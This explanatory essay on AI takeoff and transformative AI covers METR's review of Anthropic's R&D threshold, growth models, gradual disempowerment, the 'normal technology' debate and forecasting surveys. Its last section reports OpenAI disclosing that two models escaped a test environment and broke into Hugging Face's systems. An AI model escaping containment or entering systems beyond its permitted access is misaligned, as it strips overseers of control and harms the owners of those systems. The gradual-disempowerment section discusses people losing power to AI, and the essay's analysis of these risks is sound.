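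Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company crosses it when its models improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks METR's figures show that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. These thresholds are useful for safety because a company that moves twice as fast has half the time to notice its mistakes, but a company could double its pace once without accelerating any further.

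In a runaway, each equal improvement would have to take less time than the last, several times in a row, without faster growth in chips or staff, and AI would have to be the cause. Nobody has observed this. METR measured one increase in the speed of improvement, over about a year, and inferred the cause partly from evidence that outsiders cannot see. That increase would fit either the beginning of a runaway or a shift from one steady rate to a faster one.

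Another year of measurements would help tell the two apart. If Anthropic's models were then improving at four times the old rate, while the supply of chips grew no faster than before, the case for a runaway would be much stronger. If the rate stayed at double, that would count against a runaway, although AI's help might still be increasing and only making up for new ideas getting harder to find. Even several years of rising growth would not prove that progress was heading for infinity. If monthly growth went from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and kept rising by the same amount, ability would grow faster than any exponential but still be finite at every date.

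Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. A steady fall in those times would be better evidence of a runaway than another record test score, and the reports would also show when the fall had stopped.

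## How AI could transform society without a singularity

AI could transform society even if each improvement took as long as the last. The usual standard for such a change comes from Holden Karnofsky, who was running the foundation Open Philanthropy when he set it out. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compared it to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. That leaves a lot of room for judgment, so he added a more detailed definition. AI counts as transformative if it meets any one of three conditions:

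1. It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main cause of such a revolution.
2. It could do, without help and for about what employing people costs, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
3. It is itself the main cause, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

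The second condition concerns only what AI could do, so a company could meet it with a system it never sold, without changing society. Karnofsky accepted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, though he thought AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too.

None of the conditions requires superintelligence. Karnofsky imagined AI that could speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did by reading the scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, even if it were useless at most other things. But he expected that AI able to do most jobs would be far better than people at some of them.

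Other writers count smaller changes as transformative. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) distinguish three levels of transformative AI. All three involve "practically irreversible change", meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Narrowly transformative AI would change one part of life, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI would change most important parts of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would also cause extreme changes in measures of human progress, as only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have done.

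Karnofsky's "transformative AI" is therefore what they call "radically transformative AI", and people who agree that AI will be transformative may have very different changes in mind. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that readers of Open Philanthropy's definition tend to think of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually describes a much smaller change than the one Open Philanthropy means.

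### What the Industrial Revolution changed

Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* charts six measures from 1000 BCE to 2000: life expectancy, output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, the power of armies, and the share of people living in democracies. He used armies as a stand-in for technology in general because historians have unusually good records of them. All six measures changed course soon after 1800. Average life expectancy had varied by perhaps five years before then, but by 2000 it had risen by about 36 years. World output per person had stayed between $90 and $200, in 1990 prices, but by 2000 it had reached $6,539. The Black Death, which by his estimate killed almost a tenth of humanity, left no lasting mark on the chart.

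Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on happiness or relationships, and his figures for energy and armies cover only the leading regions of East and West. The cause of the change is much less certain than its size. He assumed for convenience that the Industrial Revolution caused it, but thought this could quite plausibly be wrong.

Ordinary human minds produced the steam engine, and the engine of 1712 was easy to follow. Steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed it, and the air outside pushed the piston down. People did not need a full explanation to use steam engines, which had pumped out mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first good theory of what limits a heat engine in 1824.

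The Industrial Revolution was also slow. According to AIER, British living standards stagnated or fell slightly in the late eighteenth century, and output per person then rose by 32 percent between 1800 and 1850. That is less than 0.6 percent a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* shows a chart of British output that rises so smoothly that the Industrial Revolution is hard to find. Someone watching the economy from year to year might have missed how large the change was. Higher incomes also did not always bring better health or shorter working hours, according to an economic historian writing for LSE (2022).

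AI could match the Industrial Revolution in size without explosive growth, but the change would take longer. An economy that grows by a fraction g a year doubles in ln 2/ln(1 + g) years. That is about 23 years at 3 percent, roughly the recent rate for the world, and 2.6 years at 30 percent. World output per person in 2000 was about 33 times its highest level before 1800. Another 33-fold rise would take a little over 13 years if output per person grew by 30 percent a year. At 4 percent, it would take 89 years, and most people alive today would not live to see all of it.

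### Machines that do the work at human ability

The most direct way AI could transform society is by taking over much of the work people do now, about as well as they do it. If AI did 50 percent of all work almost for free, the bottleneck formula implies that output per person would double. It would rise tenfold if AI did 90 percent, and 33-fold if AI did 97 percent.

Industry has reached shares that high before. The economist James Bessen calculated that machines took over more than 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in the nineteenth century. Yet the number of American weavers grew for decades, because cheaper cloth sold so well and every loom still needed someone to tend it. This is the usual reason for thinking that automation will not cause mass unemployment, but Karnofsky's second condition weakens it. If AI can also tend the looms, and do any new jobs the extra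 sales create, for less than a person would charge, businesses can meet higher demand by adding machines instead of workers.

Growth could then speed up without anyone making the machines cleverer. If adding machines no longer required adding people, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's robot factories, the economy would grow each year by

g = sb − d,

where s is the share of output that people reinvest in machines, b is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, and d is the share of machines that wears out. If people reinvest a quarter of output, a dollar's worth of machines produces 33 cents a year, and 5 percent wear out, growth is about 3.3 percent, which is nothing unusual. If they reinvest 40 percent, machines earn back their whole price in a year, and 10 percent wear out, growth is 30 percent. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee explosive growth. That depends on how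 quickly a machine pays for itself, and so on the price of robots, energy and raw materials, about which the cleverness of the AI tells us only a little.

### The forty-year wait for electricity

AI could also spread gradually as a general-purpose technology, one that has many uses and leads to inventions in many industries. Electricity is the standard example. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half.

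The electric motors worked well enough, but factories were tall buildings in which one engine turned long shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and build cheaper single-story factories. They had to learn how to do this, train people for it, and wait until the old factory was worth replacing.

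The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they divide the process into three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption is the decision to use the products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so better models can appear every few months while the economy changes over decades.

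Vinge would not have thought this went far enough. He expected that without superhuman minds, there would be technical riches that people "never properly absorbed". That describes the factories of 1900, but by 1930 people had learned to use electricity. His objection would be stronger if new inventions kept arriving faster than people could reorganise around the old ones. The backlog would then keep growing, although even a world that used only a tenth of what it invented might change enormously. Electric motors also could not redesign a factory, whereas AI of roughly human ability could do some of the work of adapting to new technology, by helping with planning, retraining and paperwork.

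Slow change can still be hard to foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, note that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the AI-driven election manipulation that many people had predicted did not happen. The effects of cars and social media were similarly hard to predict. A technology's effects depend on what people do with it, so they can be unexpected even when everybody understands the technology itself.

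### A workforce that can be copied

Hanson, who organised the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, described a stranger route in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). An em is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain. It has the same skills as that person and is no wiser than that person, but its owner can copy it.

Training a good lawyer takes decades and produces only one lawyer. An em, a computer emulation of that lawyer's brain, could be copied without further training for only the cost of the computer each copy runs on. In Robin Hanson's scenario, employers therefore make billions of copies of the few hundred best workers. Competition among the copies lowers wages until they barely cover the cost of running an em. Ordinary people can't live on such wages and depend on investments or charity. Meanwhile, the ems build more computers to run more ems. Hanson guessed that the economy would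 double every month or so, which would make it about 4,000 times larger after a year.

Hanson derived all this from standard economics and human-level minds. Whether it counts as a transformation without a singularity depends on how fast the ems run. He expected typical ems to run about a thousand times faster than a person, and Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that runs fast "weakly superhuman." Billions of copies running at human speed would not be individually superhuman, but they would still cause most of the fall in wages.

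Nobody can emulate a human brain, but companies already run many copies of one AI model at once. Unlike ems, these copies lack basic abilities to learn. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) is by a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, yet has argued for a year and a half that this lack makes models less productive. A new employee who forgot each day's lessons overnight would not be worth much more after a year, and a million such employees would all need the same corrections. Copying would become far more valuable if one copy could learn a job and pass on what it learned to the rest.

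### Losing influence one decision at a time

The fourth route changes who runs society, whether or not it makes anyone richer. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe it in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because these systems depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and all of them can refuse to cooperate.

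Suppose that AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in one role after another. A company replaces its analysts, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules. Each decision is sensible, and anyone who holds back falls behind competitors. As wages shrink, the state collects more of its tax from the owners of AI and less from citizens. Strikes become less effective, and a government that can replace soldiers with AI has less reason to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. AI also writes more of the news and advice that voters use to form their opinions. Eventually people may still have their votes and legal rights but little power to insist on them, even if no AI rebels or becomes more intelligent than a capable civil servant.

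According to Muehlhauser's figures, less than 1 percent of people lived in a democracy in 1800, and the share rose sharply afterwards. If democracy spread partly because industrial states needed educated and willing citizens, it could retreat once they no longer do. Norway is some evidence against this, since it has remained democratic despite large oil revenues, but it was a democracy before it found oil.

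Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and think that controlling it will make up more and more of what people do at work. That work would help keep people in control if they were free to reject AI decisions. An official who approves a thousand AI decisions a day, and whose department would fall behind if she examined them properly, has little control over them.

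### Does an intelligence explosion matter?

Almost every AI safety discussion Smith hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improving AI is near and whether companies should slow down to prevent an intelligence explosion. In his essay of 20 November 2026, he writes that he increasingly doubts this is the right discussion to have.

Smith summarises the arguments on both sides. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each further gain requires more research spending. From their model of self-improvement, they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from useless to superb within a few years, because in both fields models can check their answers and practise thousands of times. Smith also mentions a post by Naam, who argues that large teams of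 AI agents achieve less than many people believe. If Naam is right, a workforce of AI copies would accomplish less than some hope, and runaway self-improvement would be less likely.

Smith's doubt seems justified, because none of the four routes depends on how this argument is resolved. A government that watched only for signs of an intelligence explosion could miss a collapse in wages, or the slow transfer of its own decisions to machines. An explosion would still greatly affect how much time society has to adapt. A society that has 89 years, rather than 13, can replace its schools, laws and pension systems a generation at a time.

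Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people who expect superintelligence soon tend to hold together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Someone can agree with the direction of change in all three claims but reject the speed, and much of the argument over "normal" technology is this kind of disagreement.

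### Normal or profoundly abnormal

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", but they also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not mean unimportant. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes AI as transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. By Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's standards, that is a different level of transformation from electricity or the internet. The two comparisons are compatible if AI changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did but spreads at the pace of electricity. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan said the transformation would unfold "over decades".

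Their evidence comes mainly from areas where mistakes have serious consequences. They collected about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, because complicated models are hard to test for every situation. A tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

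In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, replied that the boldest users, not the most cautious, will determine the speed of adoption. While hospitals hesitated over sepsis software, doctors started asking ChatGPT about their patients. One study found that 76 percent had used it for clinical decisions, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Because a chatbot works a bit like a human assistant, people can use it without new equipment, training or their employer's permission.

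Electric motors could not get into factories that way, so the comparison with electricity probably makes AI adoption look too slow. But the surveys counted how many people used AI, not how much it changed their work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, though it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study estimated the gain in labour productivity at a quarter of that share, or less than 1 percent. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot may make fewer mistakes, but the hospital still has the same number of beds, nurses and operating theatres. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since one short session can influence a major policy.

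They also disagree about learning from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could not safely test poor driving software on public roads. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from software that learned inefficiently. This is a good answer for driving, although teenagers already have 16 years' experience of moving around in the world. But some things take time to learn however fast the learner is, such as what a pension reform does over 20 years.

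The two sides disagree most about whether AI will soon improve itself until such limits stop mattering. The AI Futures Project expects this within 2 to 10 years. It agrees that progress will be continuous but expects it to be very steep. Narayanan now says that his framework holds unless something like self-improvement breaks the pattern, although he does not believe that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. This exception makes his framework easier to defend but less informative, since it no longer covers the case they disagree about most.

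Some critics think it is wrong to call AI a "normal technology" even if there is no singularity. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats such AI as conscious and therefore as a new human-like form of life, the first that people would have dealt with since the Neanderthals died out. The post argues that "normal" AI would also be highly abnormal in other ways, even if we set aside the debate about consciousness.

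In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects. They complain that people who notice a bottleneck, such as clinical trials, often stop there. They would rather ask how to make trials faster. If they succeed in easing such bottlenecks, AI will spread sooner than their own framework predicts.

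### Why economists disagree

Economists who expect small gains usually start with the tasks AI can do now. Daron Acemoglu of MIT made the best-known estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He combined findings that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks and that automating about 23 percent of those would be profitable within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. If AI cuts the cost of these tasks by about 15 percent, the economy gains 0.046 × 0.15, or roughly 0.7 percent, over the decade.

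The estimate depends heavily on the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth* (2024), used the same approach with other studies of what AI can do. Their middle estimate was about 0.7 percent per year, ten times Acemoglu's. His inputs came from models now several generations old, and his figures for the share of tasks and the savings now look too low.

Even generous inputs to this formula would not give explosive growth. If AI halved the cost of half of all tasks, the formula would give a one-time gain of 25 percent. It leaves out new inventions and the reinvestment in g = sb − d. Tom Davidson included both in a 2021 study for Open Philanthropy and found that growth could reach 30 percent a year if AI could replace people in research as well as in production. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the objections in 2023 and thought explosive growth was plausible, but that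 nobody could justifiably be confident of it.

So the two groups are mostly answering different questions. One estimates how much present AI will save on present tasks, while the other considers what an economy would do if it no longer needed human labour. The history of steam suggests caution in using the first answer to judge the second. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added only 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1830, and about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870. An economist making a calculation like Acemoglu's in 1800 could have been right about the next ten years and still failed to foresee the Industrial Revolution.

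### What AI can do and what the statistics show

The best direct test of the first route is probably the Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They collected 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. The average project had taken a person nearly 29 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

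That is a 16-fold rise in 13 months, but it doesn't mean AI can do 41 percent of human work. The projects leave out physical work, teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client along the way, so even a score of 100 percent would not meet Karnofsky's second condition. The clients also can't tell in advance which results will be good.

The need to check AI's work affects how quickly people adopt it. Suppose that a freelancer charges $600, an attempt by AI costs almost nothing, and checking the result costs $100. The client tries AI first and hires the freelancer only if the result is bad. If AI succeeds 2.5 percent of the time, the average cost is 100 + 0.975 × 600, or $685, so hiring the freelancer directly is cheaper. At 41.3 percent, the average cost is $452, a saving of about a quarter. The client breaks even at 16.7 percent, where the expected saving on the freelancer equals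 the cost of checking. AI that improves steadily can therefore make no difference to a trade for years and then change all of it quite quickly.

Official statistics had shown no transformation by the end of 2025. American output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, compared with nearly 3 percent during the computer boom of 1995 to 2005. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated third-quarter growth in 2025 at an annual rate of 4.9 percent. That would be remarkable if it lasted, but quarterly figures are erratic, and companies can raise output per hour for many reasons besides AI. Unemployment stayed between 4 and 5 percent throughout 2025.

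Totals like these can hide changes in particular groups. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from a large American payroll company and reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen about 13 percent relative to other jobs since late 2022. Older workers in the same jobs saw no such decline. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations, found no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out average changes of more than 1 percent. Both results could be right if employers hire fewer beginners before they change anything for existing staff. The American decline might also have other causes, such as higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies.

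A historian of technology told a conference that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, How to Think About Technology, 2026). The employment and productivity figures up to 2025 are consistent with that. But most of the rise in the Remote Labor Index came later, and a client in the example above had no reason to use an agent that succeeded only 2.5 percent of the time.

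## How forecasters separate transformation from a singularity

Forecasts about AI can cover what it will be able to do, how it will affect the world, or how quickly one stage will follow another, and many combine all three. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) opens with the prediction that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. It isn't clear how to score that prediction if superhuman AI arrives on time but the economy takes thirty years to change.

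*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, divides the path from an AI capability to its effects into stages. The capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. People then build it into widely used products, and later it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. The review treats takeoff speed as a separate question.

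A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most valuable work as well as people.

Vinge's singularity is a claim about ability and speed. Transformation is a claim about effects, so evidence for one can leave the other open.

### Deciding when AI has reached human level

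The forecasting site Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, uses a list of tests to settle questions about AGI. For its main question, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, exchanging text, images and audio with judges who are trying to expose it. It must also assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from the instructions, average 90 percent on a large collection of exam questions with at least 75 percent in every subject, and solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. An older question about "weakly general" AI has easier tests, including the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

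Anyone can check whether a system has passed the tests, but the tests may not match what people care about. A program that could replace most office workers would fail if it couldn't use a robot to build the model Ferrari. Sarma and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and they warn that the site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

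In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

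Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Yet the forecast dates for the two are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. The gap is better evidence of how much a question's wording affects the answers. It is about five times the 13 years by which the forecast for machine intelligence had moved since the previous year's survey.

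The RAND review itself mixes up two definitions. In places, high-level machine intelligence means outperforming people at every task, and elsewhere it means doing most professions as well as a typical person, a much easier standard from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. (Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked it.)

A forecasting question can also be settled by a vote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey of its expert panel in April and May 2026. Panelists predicted whether, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI existed. To count as AGI, a system would have to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour, and outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every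 mainly non-physical occupation.

The median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of happening and, if it does happen, a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050. The institute's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast, but those two answers imply only a 40 percent chance of AGI by then (0.8 × 0.5). The median expert's conditional forecast reaches 75 percent in 2065, which implies an overall chance of 60 percent. If the overall chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50 percent around 2057.

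Votes can also be hard to interpret. In another question, panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030. One forecaster might answer "60 percent moderate" because moderate progress seems 60 percent likely, while another might have no doubt that progress will fall between two descriptions and so expect the panel to split. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics explained an error of this kind.

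The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what a company would prefer. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Companies can have both, so they may never face that choice, and outsiders would have to guess what they would choose. The project doesn't use a simple test score because, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, nobody knows what time horizon would mean that AI had automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

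In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. The same month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* on experts who had brought their dates forward, including the forecasting group Sentinel, which moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

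These forecasts change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the project's most aggressive model assigned a probability of less than 4 percent to the speedup that its members inferred from METR's report three months later. That is a good reason to distrust the model's precision, though it underestimated the speed of progress.

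Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects, underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

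### Measuring the effect on the world

In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more. Muehlhauser later explained in a footnote that the effects need not have appeared by then, as long as they were more or less "locked in", so the economy could look ordinary in 2036 even if transformative AI had arrived. To decide whether it had, people would have to judge which effects were already inevitable, which is much harder than measuring a growth rate.

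The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to place AI on a scale of importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of being at level 8 by 2040, 24 percent for level 9 and 11 percent for level 10.

These answers imply a 70 percent chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity, a level of impact that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count as transformative. They imply only a 35 percent chance that it will matter at least as much as agriculture, which is closer to Karnofsky's standard. So whether these experts expect transformative AI by 2040 depends on the definition.

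*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separated AI's abilities from their effects more carefully. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the 560 respondents were 401 ordinary Americans, 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, and 38 forecasters with very good records. They first predicted the American economy given everything they expected to happen, then under three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030, whether or not people had adopted it. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people.

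In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this about a 14 percent chance. If it happened, they expected annual growth of 3.5 percent by 2050, compared with a median forecast of 2.5 percent overall. At that rate, the economy would double in about 20 years instead of 28, a large change but nowhere near explosive growth.

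Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came mostly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different views of how soon it would exist. Better tests of AI would therefore leave much of the argument unresolved. The economists' forecasts also varied much more under the rapid scenario, so 3.5 percent does not represent a consensus. They may be right about slow adoption and infrastructure shortages, but they were drawing on a history without machines like those in the scenario.

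### Measuring the gap between stages

Forecasters can estimate how quickly change would follow an event without predicting when the event will happen. In 2022, AI Impacts asked 738 researchers what would happen after high-level machine intelligence arrived. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that within two years it would make technological progress dramatically faster worldwide, for example by a factor of ten, and an 80 percent chance that it would do so within 30 years. For machines vastly better than people at all professions, the median estimates were 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within 30.

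AI Impacts also described an argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent in 2022 thought there was an "about even chance" that the argument was broadly correct. Someone could accept it without expecting progress to keep accelerating, since progress could become ten times faster and then continue at that pace.

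Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, which would still be faster than anything in the history of the world economy. Metaculus turned this definition into a question that ordinary output statistics can settle. But those statistics could miss a very fast takeoff inside a laboratory if it happened before the company released its models.

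In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the AI Futures Project that evidence about one step towards superintelligence may be of little use for predicting the next. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, which people who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept could happen soon. They think AI would then need data from fields where it is slow to collect, a step METR did not study. The objection leaves the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 largely intact, but it weakens the case for AI that beats top experts at everything soon afterwards.

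The best-known forecasts are easier to compare when sorted by what they measure. Kurzweil's forecast comes from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises the forecast as human-level AI around 2029, followed by people and computers essentially merging around 2045.

| Measures | Forecast | What would happen | Date or probability |
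| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| Ability | AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Ability | AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| Ability | Metaculus, early 2026 | One system passes a list of tests | Median about 2033 |
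| Ability | Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Ability | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Ability | Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Ability and effect | Kurzweil, 2005 | People and computers essentially merge | About 2045 |
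| Effect | Open Philanthropy, 2016 | Transformative AI, with its effects at least locked in | At least 10% by 2036 |
| Effect | Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | AI at least as important as agriculture | 35% by 2040 |
| Effect | Economists in Karger and colleagues, 2026 | American growth if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% a year by 2050 |
| Speed | AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Much faster technological progress after machines can do every task | 80% within 30 years |

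The November forecasts fall within Vinge's window and concern the event he predicted, but they don't test his further claim that people would find the results harder to understand.

### Early signs in the economy and the culture

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in economic data. He used the word for a point after which growth keeps accelerating as computers replace other inputs. Whether that happens depends on how easily computers can replace those inputs.

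Suppose that computing becomes cheaper relative to everything else, so that its relative price is multiplied by p. In the standard model, spending on computing relative to everything else is multiplied by

p^(1 − σ),

where σ measures how readily people substitute one for the other. If the price halves and σ is 2, relative spending on computing doubles, and computing becomes a larger part of the economy. If σ is 0.5, relative spending falls by about 29 percent. People then spend a growing share of their money on things that computers can't provide, and slow progress in those things holds back the whole economy.

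Nordhaus tested whether spending shifted towards information technology as it got cheaper and whether productivity growth was accelerating. He also tested whether the owners of capital were getting a growing share of income, and whether computers and software made up a growing share of capital. Most of his tests counted against an approaching singularity. The shares of income and capital were growing, but he estimated that at recent rates they would take about a century to reach the levels in his model.

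One of these measures has moved further in the direction he described. According to official US figures, workers' share of output in non-farm businesses fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. At the average rate of decline since 2000, it would take well over a century to reach zero. A rising capital share is also weak evidence of a singularity, because full automation could give nearly all income to the owners of machines while the economy grew at a constant rate.

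Vinge had suggested less formal signs in 1993. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a "steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would soon seem ordinary. He thought the time a new idea took to enter the culture had fallen from decades to about 18 months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. Other creative people would start to have trouble imagining the future, as science fiction writers already did.

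AI's progress in mathematics and freelance work fits the first sign, and the others are hard to measure. All the signs could also appear in a transformation without superhuman minds. Vinge expected the final step to surprise even the researchers who caused it, so he may have doubted that any list of signs could give much warning.

### When Altman announced the singularity

In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, explains that Altman was referring to researchers using AI to help develop better AI, which Altman called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". In Vinge's metaphor, the future beyond the event horizon is unpredictable, but Altman went on to predict AI with novel insights in 2026 and useful robots in 2027.

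In a podcast interview published on 25 July 2026, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Elon Musk also announced that the singularity had arrived. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Altman's version is a gradual change that begins while people remain in control and daily life seems normal. Almost any new ability could count as a sign of such a change.

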